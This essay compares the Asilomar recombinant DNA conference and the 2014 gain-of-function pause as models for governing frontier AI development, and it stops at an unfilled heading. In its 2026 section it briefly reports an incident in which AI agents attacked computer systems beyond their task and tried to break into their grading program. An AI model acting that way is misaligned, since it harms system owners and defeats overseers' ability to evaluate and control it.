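# Asilomar and the gain-of-function pause as models for deciding whether frontier AI is built

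## The two episodes and the question they raise

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Seven months later a conference at Asilomar, a meeting centre on the Californian coast, agreed on terms for restarting most of that work. In October 2014 the United States government began a three-year pause in funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while officials worked out how to review such projects individually. Both episodes bear on the open question of who should decide whether a company builds the next frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day), and on what terms. Asilomar is the usual example of researchers deciding for themselves, and the 2014 pause is an example of a government deciding for them, though both descriptions need some correction.

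### What the experiments were, and what people feared

Scientists make recombinant DNA in the laboratory by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By the summer of 1974, researchers had joined frog DNA to bacterial DNA and found that a bacterium would copy both, and several groups planned to try DNA from viruses and other animals next. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of this research in the United States, expected it to explain hereditary defects and perhaps to let microbes manufacture medicines (NIH, 1976).

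The worry was about the bacterium used to copy the DNA, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) warned that new DNA put into *E. coli* might spread through human, animal, plant or bacterial populations. It singled out experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It also singled out experiments that would join DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria, which it said might raise the incidence of cancer. The paper discussed accidents but not deliberate misuse, and it acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", with few data available.

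Laboratory workers were closest to the danger. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor raised this with Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who later led the work on the letter, before Berg had published his first paper on the method. Berg could not be certain his own staff were safe, and he held off. Many of the people taking up the work were biochemists, who thought of viruses more as chemical reagents than as things that infect people and had not learned microbiologists' habits of caution.

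The U.S. Government (2014), in answers to common questions about its funding pause, used "gain of function" to mean any modification that gives a biological agent a new or stronger activity. The policy dispute concerns experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, which the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) describes as a small subset of that work. Researchers do these experiments because influenza viruses change all the time in nature, and knowing which changes let a strain spread can help people judge which strains might start a pandemic and which vaccines or drugs to prepare.

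In the gain-of-function debate, people feared misuse as well as accidents. The debate began in 2011 and 2012 over NIH-funded studies of how H5N1, a dangerous bird flu, might spread between mammals through the air. Critics asked whether an enhanced virus might escape, whether the work should have been done, and whether it was safe to publish the results. *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, in Lincoln Daily News, describes the feared misuse as biological warfare or terrorism.

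The hazard also differed in kind from that of 1974. Berg and his co-signers worried that a mostly harmless gut bacterium might accidentally become dangerous. The viruses at issue in 2014 were already dangerous, and the pause covered only experiments that a reasonable person would expect to make them more dangerous.

### The episodes in outline

The recombinant DNA episode ran for three years. Scientists at a research conference in the summer of 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, to look into the hazards. The Academy's committee, chaired by Berg, published a letter in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking for a voluntary moratorium, which had no legal force. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, with some lawyers and 16 journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg,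 Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should proceed under containment, but that a few experiments were too dangerous for any containment available at the time. Containment meant using physical barriers and weakened organisms to keep laboratory material from escaping or surviving outside. On 23 June 1976 NIH replaced these recommendations with its own, stricter Guidelines, which governed its laboratories and everyone who held its grants or contracts.

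The gain-of-function pause lasted thirty-eight months, although the U.S. Government (2014) had given itself less than a year to adopt a new policy. The pause began on 17 October 2014, after safety breaches with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air among mammals. In January 2017 it issued guidance on reviewing such projects, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), adopted its version on 19 December 2017. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on NIH funding the same day. From then on, a department-level panel reviewed any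 proposal likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it. That arrangement has not lasted. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that in July 2026 the government ended federal funding for what it calls "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

### Five decisions inside one

"Who decides" runs together five jobs, and different people can hold each of them.

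- **Raising the alarm.** Somebody has to understand the work well enough to see a danger in it, and be willing to say so while colleagues are still enthusiastic.
- **Halting the work.** This takes authority over the people at the bench, or at least their respect.
- **Writing the terms.** The terms set which experiments may go ahead and with what precautions. The job needs technical knowledge, and the people who have most of that knowledge usually want to get on with the experiments.
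- **Enforcing the terms.** The enforcer needs something to withhold or some penalty to impose.
- **Ending the halt.** Whoever holds this job can end a halt too early, or can let it run on for years by failing to agree on what comes next.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976 | Gain-of-function research, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | Biologists in the field, some of them doing the experiments | Other scientists, then officials after accidents at federal laboratories |
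| Who halts the work | The researchers, at the request of a National Academy committee | The White House, by stopping new federal money; researchers elsewhere only if they choose |
| Who writes the terms | The Asilomar conference in outline, NIH in detail | The White House and HHS, with advice from scientists |
| Who enforces them | At first nobody; from 1976 NIH, through its grants and contracts | The federal agencies that fund the work |
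| Who ends the halt | The Asilomar conference | Each federal agency for itself; in practice HHS |

The scientists acted with a good deal of government involvement. Berg and his co-signers wrote as a committee of the National Academy, with its endorsement. Their letter called for the halt and asked the director of NIH to set up a body to devise guidelines. Two federal agencies, NIH and the National Science Foundation, supported the Asilomar project. The Academy's officers approved the summary statement before it went out.

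The popular picture of Asilomar is least accurate about enforcement. The moratorium had no enforcer and apparently needed none, since the National Library of Medicine describes it as universally observed. But it had to hold for only seven months, with a conference already promised at the end. The looser understandings that came out of Asilomar did not hold as well. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, recalled that by the spring of 1976 they "were losing their hold on the scientists". He gave this as one reason for not delaying the Guidelines, and also mentioned confusion in the field and towns threatening rules of their own. The Guidelines replaced those understandings with a funding condition, which binds a laboratory because it accepts a grant. The first Guidelines covered only research that NIH supported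 (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so a company using its own money could ignore them without breaking any law.

The government's pause was also partly voluntary. In October 2014 it withheld funding, but the research remained legal for anyone who could find money elsewhere, and officials could only "encourage" those researchers to stop. The government did stop experiments it was funding under contract, but it described those under grants already awarded as "subject to a voluntary pause". For virologists partway through a grant, the pause was therefore a request, much like the Berg letter forty years earlier.

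Scientists also had a large part in writing the terms. The White House asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused, to draft recommendations, and asked the National Academies to hold public meetings on the draft. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that the pause affected 18 projects at first, 7 of which later received exemptions.

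The 2017 guidance let each department lift its own pause by adopting a suitable review, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies* from ASPR, the HHS office for preparedness. Only HHS ever built such a review. It was also the only department that reported funding this kind of research, so the others may have had little reason to build one.

The two episodes differ most clearly in who stopped the work and who restarted it. In 1974 the scientists who asked for the halt were giving up their own experiments. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose work had set off the alarm the summer before, both signed the letter, and a meeting made up mainly of scientists agreed to resume. In 2014 the halt came from outside the laboratories and surprised many researchers, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Some scientists were pleased, including Marc Lipsitch,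 a Harvard epidemiologist, who called it "really excellent news". Others had grants at stake, and neither group could say when funding would resume.

### Frontier models and the events of 2026

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Because its capability is general, one such model may write software, work through a problem in biology and look for weaknesses in a computer network, so its dangers are not confined to one kind of experiment that a committee could list. Today's frontier model will also be an ordinary one before long, so a law needs a more stable definition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests a threshold of computing power above which testing would be compulsory, an idea he bases on the certification of aircraft.

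Only a few companies train frontier models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These developers compete for the same customers and pay for the work with their own revenue and their investors' money. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, an article in Harvard International Review, contrasts the 1970s, when many of the scientists concerned worked together across universities, with the present, when most people developing AI work for private firms. This difference matters greatly for the enforcement row of the table. NIH could write rules in 1976, and the White House could impose a pause in 2014, because laboratories wanted federal grants. No agency has comparable control over funding for frontier AI, so a government that wants to stop a training run needs some other means, most obviously a law. A developer that stops voluntarily has to contend with rivals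 that continue.

People had proposed pausing AI development as early as 2023. Amodei thought the idea made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about future dangers. By September 2026 he had come to favor slowing development, though not stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that since about that summer AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, which could make them advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same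 inclinations could do much more. Amodei sells the technology he was warning about, which is a reason to read him with some care, but it also puts him in roughly the same position as Cohen and Boyer in 1974.

Both ways of deciding then came up within weeks of each other. Other major developers backed the call to slow down, while policymakers could not agree on how to respond (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). On 29 September tech leaders met President Trump at the White House, and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes one of its terms as "police yourselves". Yet officials were already considering whether to give the accord legal force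 (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). In November Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a model, and Amodei asked for binding rules (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Measured against the five jobs, events in autumn 2026 look like an early and incomplete Asilomar. People inside the field raised the alarm. One developer had postponed some of its own work, but there was no industry-wide halt to end. The White House and the companies had agreed on some terms, and the companies that signed them also enforced them.

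## The case for researchers setting the terms: Asilomar, 1973 to 1976

Paul Berg gave up one of his own experiments nearly three years before he asked other biologists to do the same. In 1971 his group at Stanford planned to join genes from *E. coli* to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg later said he had hoped to use the virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the group, also wanted to know whether bacteria would copy the virus's DNA. She described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, where Robert Pollack heard about it. Pollack telephoned Berg to object that he would be putting genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

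Berg spent the next few months asking other people what they thought. He lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people discussed the hazards over beer until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. That autumn he told his group to postpone the step that had alarmed Pollack. They went on to make the hybrid DNA but did not put it into bacteria. The postponement became indefinite the following spring, when one of them left for another university.

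Berg also organized a meeting on the dangers of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended it in January 1973, at the same conference centre that hosted the famous meeting two years later. They found no evidence that the viruses they worked with caused cancer in people. Some of them worried about the drawbacks of precautions. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale said that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower work, and that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that he could not accept those deaths so easily, because the victims might have had nothing to do with the research. Two years later, Watson was arguing for fewer restrictions.

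### The vote and the letter

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal week-long meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen had a convenient way of joining DNA from different sources. That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the dangers. The chairs could offer only the last morning. After about half an hour of discussion, the attendees who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and agreed to publish their request.

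Singer and Söll (1973) told the Academy's president that some of the new hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They suggested that a committee study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines should that seem necessary". They did not propose stopping any experiments.

A smaller group came up with the idea of a halt. The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, as Singer had suggested, and he and six colleagues met for a day at MIT on 17 April 1974. Berg remembered one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts "we'd tell people not to do these experiments". Four more biologists, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, later signed the resulting letter, which cites their experiments.

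In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the signers asked everyone to defer Type 1 experiments, which involved antibiotic resistance and toxins, and Type 2 experiments, which involved DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses. They asked researchers to weigh experiments with DNA from ordinary animal cells carefully, noting that many such cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses, but left the decision to each laboratory. They did not ask anyone to defer other experiments in the field.

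They also said the halt should last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. An international conference early in 1975 would take up the question. The signers admitted that their request might mean abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

Some biologists criticized the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, complained to the journal *Nature* that the signers could have been less pompous. His complaint was partly justified, because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version of the letter, which made his long-standing research appear to be off limits. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama thought the letter did not go far enough in some respects. He sent a 16-page memorandum to the signers and hundreds of other biologists, promising to stop the Type 1 experiments he was already doing and not to start any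 of Type 2.

### Four days in February

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. The organizers invited people who were doing recombinant DNA research or thinking of doing it, and experts who could help assess the dangers. Reporters could listen to everything on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended.

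David Baltimore, an MIT virologist and one of the organizers, opened the meeting by telling the audience that the hazards mattered more that week than the benefits, and that if they could not agree there was nobody else to turn to. Technical talks then took up most of Monday. Anderson and a British colleague presented evidence that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria, but the audience made little use of it. According to Fredrickson, the idea that K-12 might turn into a serious pathogen was not dismissed until 1977, when another meeting went through similar reasoning.

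The arguments began on Tuesday. A panel under Richard Novick had written a long scheme for classifying experiments with bacteria. Anderson asked panel members who had experience with organisms that cause epidemics to raise their hands, and the panel had to admit it had too little. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without the panel's categorical restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, then asked whether anyone present believed the work carried absolutely no hazard.

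That afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment, which meant redesigning the bacteria, and the DNA they carried, so that neither could survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not quite new, but it caught on. Some specialists in viruses that infect bacteria worked late, and by morning they had designed, on paper, a safer way to carry foreign DNA. This is probably the best argument for letting researchers run such a meeting, because officials could not have produced that design.

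The panel on animal viruses wrote only a two-page report, and most members were content with the existing rules for handling tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was the lone dissenter, and wanted to wait until researchers had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the panel issued a new report that endorsed weakened organisms as well as physical barriers.

On Wednesday a third panel put experiments with unsorted fragments of animal DNA into its highest hazard class, which dismayed researchers who had no access to the few laboratories that could meet the standard. Lawyers spoke after dinner. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained what might happen to scientists if someone fell ill, and suggested in passing that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their experiments. Fredrickson thought the evening made the audience more determined to settle the matter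 themselves. The organizers stayed up all night writing a draft.

Berg had until noon on Thursday to get agreement. He hoped to avoid a string of votes, but Brenner asked the room to vote on a simple proposition, that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and "the pause is over". Almost everyone raised a hand. The details were much harder to agree on, and one man shouted that the organizers had "prostituted" his panel's statement. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

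About four people voted no, including Cohen and Watson, who had both signed the Berg letter, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist. Lederberg had warned on Tuesday that the recommendations might become legislation. As far as Fredrickson's account shows, none of the three wanted stricter rules. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky each said later that they had also voted no.

The organizers kept much of the control over the final text. They redrafted it after the vote to take account of the ballots and later written comments. The conference never discussed one section of the overnight draft, which was apparently about how to monitor compliance. The organizers left that section out of the published statement and sent the Academy an outline of a monitoring scheme as an appendix to their own report. The conference therefore did less on enforcement than on any other part of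 the problem.

### Matching containment to risk

The Summary Statement that Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) rests on two principles. Researchers should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and his colleagues conceded that estimating the risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

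To estimate an experiment's risk, a researcher first considered where the DNA came from. DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature seemed least worrying, because the experiment would probably produce nothing that nature had not already produced. DNA from birds and mammals seemed more worrying, because it might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The estimated risk determined which of four levels of physical containment the experiment needed. At the lowest level, people wore laboratory coats, disinfected waste promptly and did not eat at the bench. At the next level, only laboratory staff could enter, and they used safety cabinets for procedures likely to create spray. At the moderate level, staff also wore gloves, and lower air pressure kept air from flowing out of the room. Laboratories at the highest level had airlocks, showers and treatment for everything that left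 the building.

From the moderate level upward, researchers also had to use bacteria and carrier DNA with a reduced ability to grow outside the laboratory. Berg and his colleagues thought this could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but they wanted rigorous tests before anyone relied on it. They recommended deferring three kinds of experiment for which they thought no available combination of precautions was good enough: those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, those with toxin genes, and large-scale work with recombinants that could make harmful products.

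NIH kept this method in the Guidelines it issued in June 1976 and specified it in much more detail. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed facility. Biological containment for *E. coli* ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain with existing carrier DNA. EK2 was a weakened version that had passed laboratory tests showing that the foreign DNA would rarely survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other relevant environments. Almost every experiment with *E. coli* required a level of each.

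If a researcher wanted to study a bird's genes, the required containment levels depended on how much she knew about the DNA she was using.

| What the researcher puts into the bacteria | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted fragments of the bird's whole DNA | P3 | EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure, with evidence that it carries no harmful genes | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 | EK2 or EK1, depending on the choice of physical level |
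| A fragment that she has already copied, examined rigorously and found free of harmful genes | P2 | EK1 |

With unsorted fragments, the researcher could not know which genes would end up in which bacterium, so she had to assume that some might be harmful. Purifying one fragment removed most of that uncertainty and allowed her to lower the requirements for either the laboratory or the bacterial strain by one level. Once she had examined the copied fragment thoroughly, she could work in a fairly ordinary laboratory with an ordinary strain. She could therefore relax precautions during a single project as she learned more, without any change to the Guidelines.

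If she had chosen a monkey instead of a bird, she would have needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, and only a few P4 laboratories existed. Even for the bird, she would have had little choice of organisms, because NIH had certified only three EK2 combinations by then. The participants at Asilomar had expected safer organisms soon, and the wait for them further delayed the most closely controlled experiments.

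### From recommendations to a funding condition

The Summary Statement was advisory, and it urged individual scientists to follow it until national bodies had written codes of practice. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. According to NIH, the committee debated three versions of permanent guidelines in public meetings over the next sixteen months. A second committee, which advised the NIH director, brought in consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

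Researchers still did most of the writing. Eight of the fourteen people on Singer's list of the Advisory Committee in July 1976 also appear on Fredrickson's list of Asilomar participants. They included Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter, and Szybalski, who had voted against the conference statement. Only one member, a professor of public affairs, clearly came from outside science and medicine. Novick's panel report, which had so irritated people on the Tuesday of the conference, served as a template.

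Yet the committee departed from what researchers wanted by forbidding more experiments than Asilomar had, including releasing recombinant organisms into the environment and making plant diseases more virulent. The Summary Statement would have let a researcher with strong enough containment extend the antibiotic resistance of human pathogens, but the Guidelines ruled out transferring drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally if this might compromise the drug's use against disease.

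NIH applied the Guidelines through its ordinary grant applications. An investigator had to estimate the hazards of her experiment, say what containment she would use, and include a certificate that the necessary facilities and training were in place. Her university had to set up a biohazard committee, which could inspect the laboratory. The panel of scientists that judged the application's scientific merit also judged her estimate of the hazards, and could refer unresolved disagreements to the Advisory Committee or a new NIH office. NIH sent the Guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. It also asked journal editors to have authors describe their containment, so that other scientists could see whether a published experiment had followed the Guidelines.

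Most of the responsibility stayed with the investigator, who knew the experiment best but also wanted to do it. But someone else now checked her judgment before she received any money. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency had told their grantees to follow the Guidelines. The Congressional Research Service later described how an interagency committee extended the arrangement to federally funded research generally. Singer could only anticipate that companies would comply voluntarily.

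### What the organizers say for it

Baltimore, Berg and Singer have all since defended Asilomar. In *Asilomar*, Baltimore (2017) called it a landmark because it involved "a group of scientists grappling with their responsibility to society". Their case has four parts, some better supported by evidence than others.

In their report, the organizers argued that researchers should set the terms because of their expertise. They had limited attendance to get a frank discussion, and had let specialists in each area choose the speakers and draft the proposals. This process produced the safer organisms and a classification that working scientists could apply. But molecular biologists knew much more about making recombinant DNA than about judging whether it might start an epidemic, as Anderson had made clear. The participants had relevant evidence about K-12 on the first day but did not know what to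 do with it.

Letting researchers set the terms was also fast. Seven months after the Berg letter, they had terms for resuming their work and NIH had interim rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, thought this speed was essential because the scientists settled the issue before an "entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition" could form. A legislature would probably have taken longer, if only because its members would first have had to learn about recombinant DNA.

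Berg gave most weight to public trust. He argued that the public believed the scientists about what should happen next because they had raised the alarm despite having every reason to keep quiet. It also helped that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants and could report all the quarrels. Fredrickson's account fits less easily with this. He remembered half a decade of recriminations, with local disputes and attempts to ban the research in court. Distillations describes Berg, shortly after he turned 50, declining to tell a television interviewer whether he had any regrets. The scientists may well have started with more trust than if someone else had exposed the risk, but they still faced a long fight. They did avoid restrictive national legislation, which had been one of their main worries.

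The last part of the case is the most persuasive. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, argued that when people know little about a risk, they should start with strict guidelines and change them promptly as they learn more. They contrasted this with environmental rules adopted only after a disaster, or kept long after a risk has turned out to be minimal. NIH did start with strict guidelines, and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some were part of good high-school courses.

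However, every important change after 1976 went in the direction researchers wanted. The evidence was reassuring, and a committee of biologists readily acted on it. Nobody found out whether it would have tightened the rules as readily if the evidence had been bad. There is some reason to think it might have, because NIH and its advisers made the Guidelines stricter than the Summary Statement without any new evidence of harm.

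Berg thought the Asilomar method would fail on questions such as embryonic stem cell research, where people disagree about ethics or religion, or have money at stake. The organizers had limited the meeting to laboratory safety and deliberately left out human genetic engineering and biological weapons.

### Why people complied

The National Library of Medicine notes that many scientists protested against the moratorium. The evidence that they all observed it anyway is that no breaches are known. Nobody was inspecting laboratories in 1974, but molecular biologists talked to one another constantly and published everything they could, so a secret experiment would have been hard to hide and of little use to the person who did it.

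In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace examined why the halt held. She wrote the study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know what Asilomar might teach people trying to reduce risks from AI. She concluded that the main reason was informal social pressure. The people asking for the halt were among the most respected in the field, and they had kept their request narrow partly so that others would accept it. She also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspected that the small size of the field helped and that commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder now.

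The participants' employers also mattered. Almost everyone on the Asilomar list worked for a university, a government laboratory or a publicly supported institute, and only a handful came from companies such as Merck, General Electric and Searle. A university biologist who waited seven months might lose a discovery to a rival, a serious loss for a scientist, but her rivals were waiting too, and her employer would not lose its market.

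NIH's control of research money made the later Guidelines very hard to ignore. Funding cannot fully explain the moratorium, since no grant depended on observing it. But researchers in 1974 knew that Berg's committee had asked NIH to set up an advisory body, and they could guess that their main funder would soon take a position on their experiments. They were also afraid of Congress, and people agree more easily to voluntary restraint when they expect compulsory restraint otherwise. Grace lists the threat of legislation among the main motives at Asilomar, and Dworkin's talk on legal liability as another influence on the final morning.

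According to Grace, companies also followed the Guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities. They had more money to spend on safety and good reasons not to look reckless. This was a limited test of their compliance, because by then the rules allowed most of the work to go ahead.

An earlier attempt at voluntary restraint had gone less well. In 1971 Andrew Lewis had unusual hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted, but he was reluctant to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazards and took precautions. Watson, who had recently become director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis of ways he could be forced to share them. NIH later backed Lewis and supplied the viruses to outside researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding, but Fredrickson records that a number of them did not keep to it. They belonged to the same small community that observed the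 moratorium a few years later. The most likely explanation is that the moratorium was public, brief and the same for everyone, whereas each memorandum was a private promise to a young virologist few people had heard of.

### Whether the precautions would have worked

Grace concludes that Asilomar achieved nearly all its immediate aims and probably averted no disaster. Researchers stopped, met, agreed on rules and mostly followed them, but the dangers that had worried them turned out to be "close to non-existent". Berg and Singer likewise say that after millions of experiments, they knew of no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA. The only lasting safety benefit Grace identifies is better general laboratory practice, because the rules forced newcomers to learn how to handle microbes properly.

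The precautions were never tested against a real danger, so we cannot judge from the outcome how good they were. The signers of the Berg letter may still have been right to write it. People can reasonably take precautions against something that will probably not happen, and Grace found scientists still divided over whether their predecessors should have known better.

Grace therefore tried to work out what would have happened if the danger had been real. In her first scenario, the scientists see exactly what they saw in 1975 and adopt the same rules, but the research turns out to be about as dangerous as anyone had thought plausible. She thought the rules would have helped somewhat, though less than people expected at the time, because the weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers believed.

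How much they would have helped depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose, she wrote, that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and that safety procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilization, they delay it by about a month. Containment that only reduces the rate of accidents protects well against harms that people can survive and learn from, but very poorly against a harm that need happen only once. The Asilomar method allows for this by deferring experiments too dangerous for any available containment, but that depends on someone recognizing them in advance, and in this scenario nobody does.

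In the second scenario, the scientists do recognize the danger because the experiments look much worse on close examination. Grace thought they could have coped with a moderate increase in danger by moving experiments into higher categories or deferring more of them. Inventing a level of containment above their highest one would have been much harder. If most of the field had looked too dangerous, they would have had to give it up indefinitely. The seven-month moratorium is weak evidence that they would have done so, since it covered only two types of experiment and everyone could see when it would end.

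Their motives would also have discouraged restraint. Many of them wanted to get on with their work and keep outsiders from regulating it, and some believed on principle that nobody should restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack, who had made the telephone call in 1971, said he would probably have rationalized his worries away if his own work had been at stake. Grace thought strong evidence of danger might have overcome all this. She was much less sure that a shared sense of moderate risk would have been enough, and in 1975 the scientists had no strong evidence either way.

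## The case against leaving it to researchers: objections to Asilomar and what followed it

Most later criticism of Asilomar begins with the organizers' choices of who would attend and what they would discuss. They invited people who could help make experiments safe and asked them how to do it. Critics objected that this decided what counted as a risk before anyone else had spoken. Laboratory accidents counted, but new weapons and the prospect of altering human heredity did not.

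Within months of the Asilomar conference, Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because they alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. Robert Sinsheimer, the head of biology at Caltech, had attended the conference. According to Inf'OGM (2025), he complained the same year that it had ignored the social and ethical implications of the research, which might eventually lead to the engineering of human beings. In a statement to a congressional inquiry, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), critics distinguished dangers to the researchers from dangers to everyone else, and wanted the people at risk to have a part in the choice.

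In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) accepts that scientists who govern themselves may win the public's acquiescence and keep their autonomy for a while, but he thinks the eventual result has been "reactive distrust". This is hard to test because people have had many other reasons to distrust scientists since 1975. The complaints about the guest list and the agenda are easier to check.

### The guest list and the agenda

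Roger Dworkin, the law professor whose talk on liability had alarmed the participants, recalled in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978) that when people in the audience asked about public policy, the chairs ignored them or told them to wait until Wednesday night. That night, three lawyers had twenty minutes each to speak. Scientists outnumbered policy experts by about thirty-five to one. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told the audience that it was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society (Distillations, *An Absolute Good?*, 2025).

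The most vocal scientific opponents were absent from Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies, but Fredrickson records no formal discussion of the letter. Dworkin thought the group had boycotted the meeting, perhaps to avoid giving moral weight to a statement it could not stop.

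The organizers tried to include at least one prominent critic, but they did not try very hard to replace him when he could not come. Peterson (2010) reports in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that they invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the group. Beckwith suggested a younger researcher in his place, whom the organizers turned down because they wanted senior scientists. They also considered Jonathan King of MIT. Sheldon Krimsky, whose 1982 history *Genetic Alchemy* is a main source for critics of the conference, recorded that Berg and Baltimore believed King had received an invitation and that King said he had not. The vote on the last morning was nearly unanimous partly because such critics were absent.

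Dworkin objected that scientists who write the rules for scientists cannot rebut a charge of conflict of interest, even if they have behaved perfectly. This seems to me the strongest part of the critique, because it does not depend on anyone's motives. He did not accuse the organizers of bad faith. They had alerted the public, invited reporters and risked their colleagues' anger, and he doubted that any of them had benefited.

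He also thought the conference came too late. By February 1975 the technique existed, everyone in the field knew about it, and people were excited. As far as he could tell, the idea of not doing the research at all never came up. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, likewise says people should debate a technology before it becomes a commercial reality. Cobb also thinks it is already too late to do much to restrict AI.

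### The patent and the Soviet delegates

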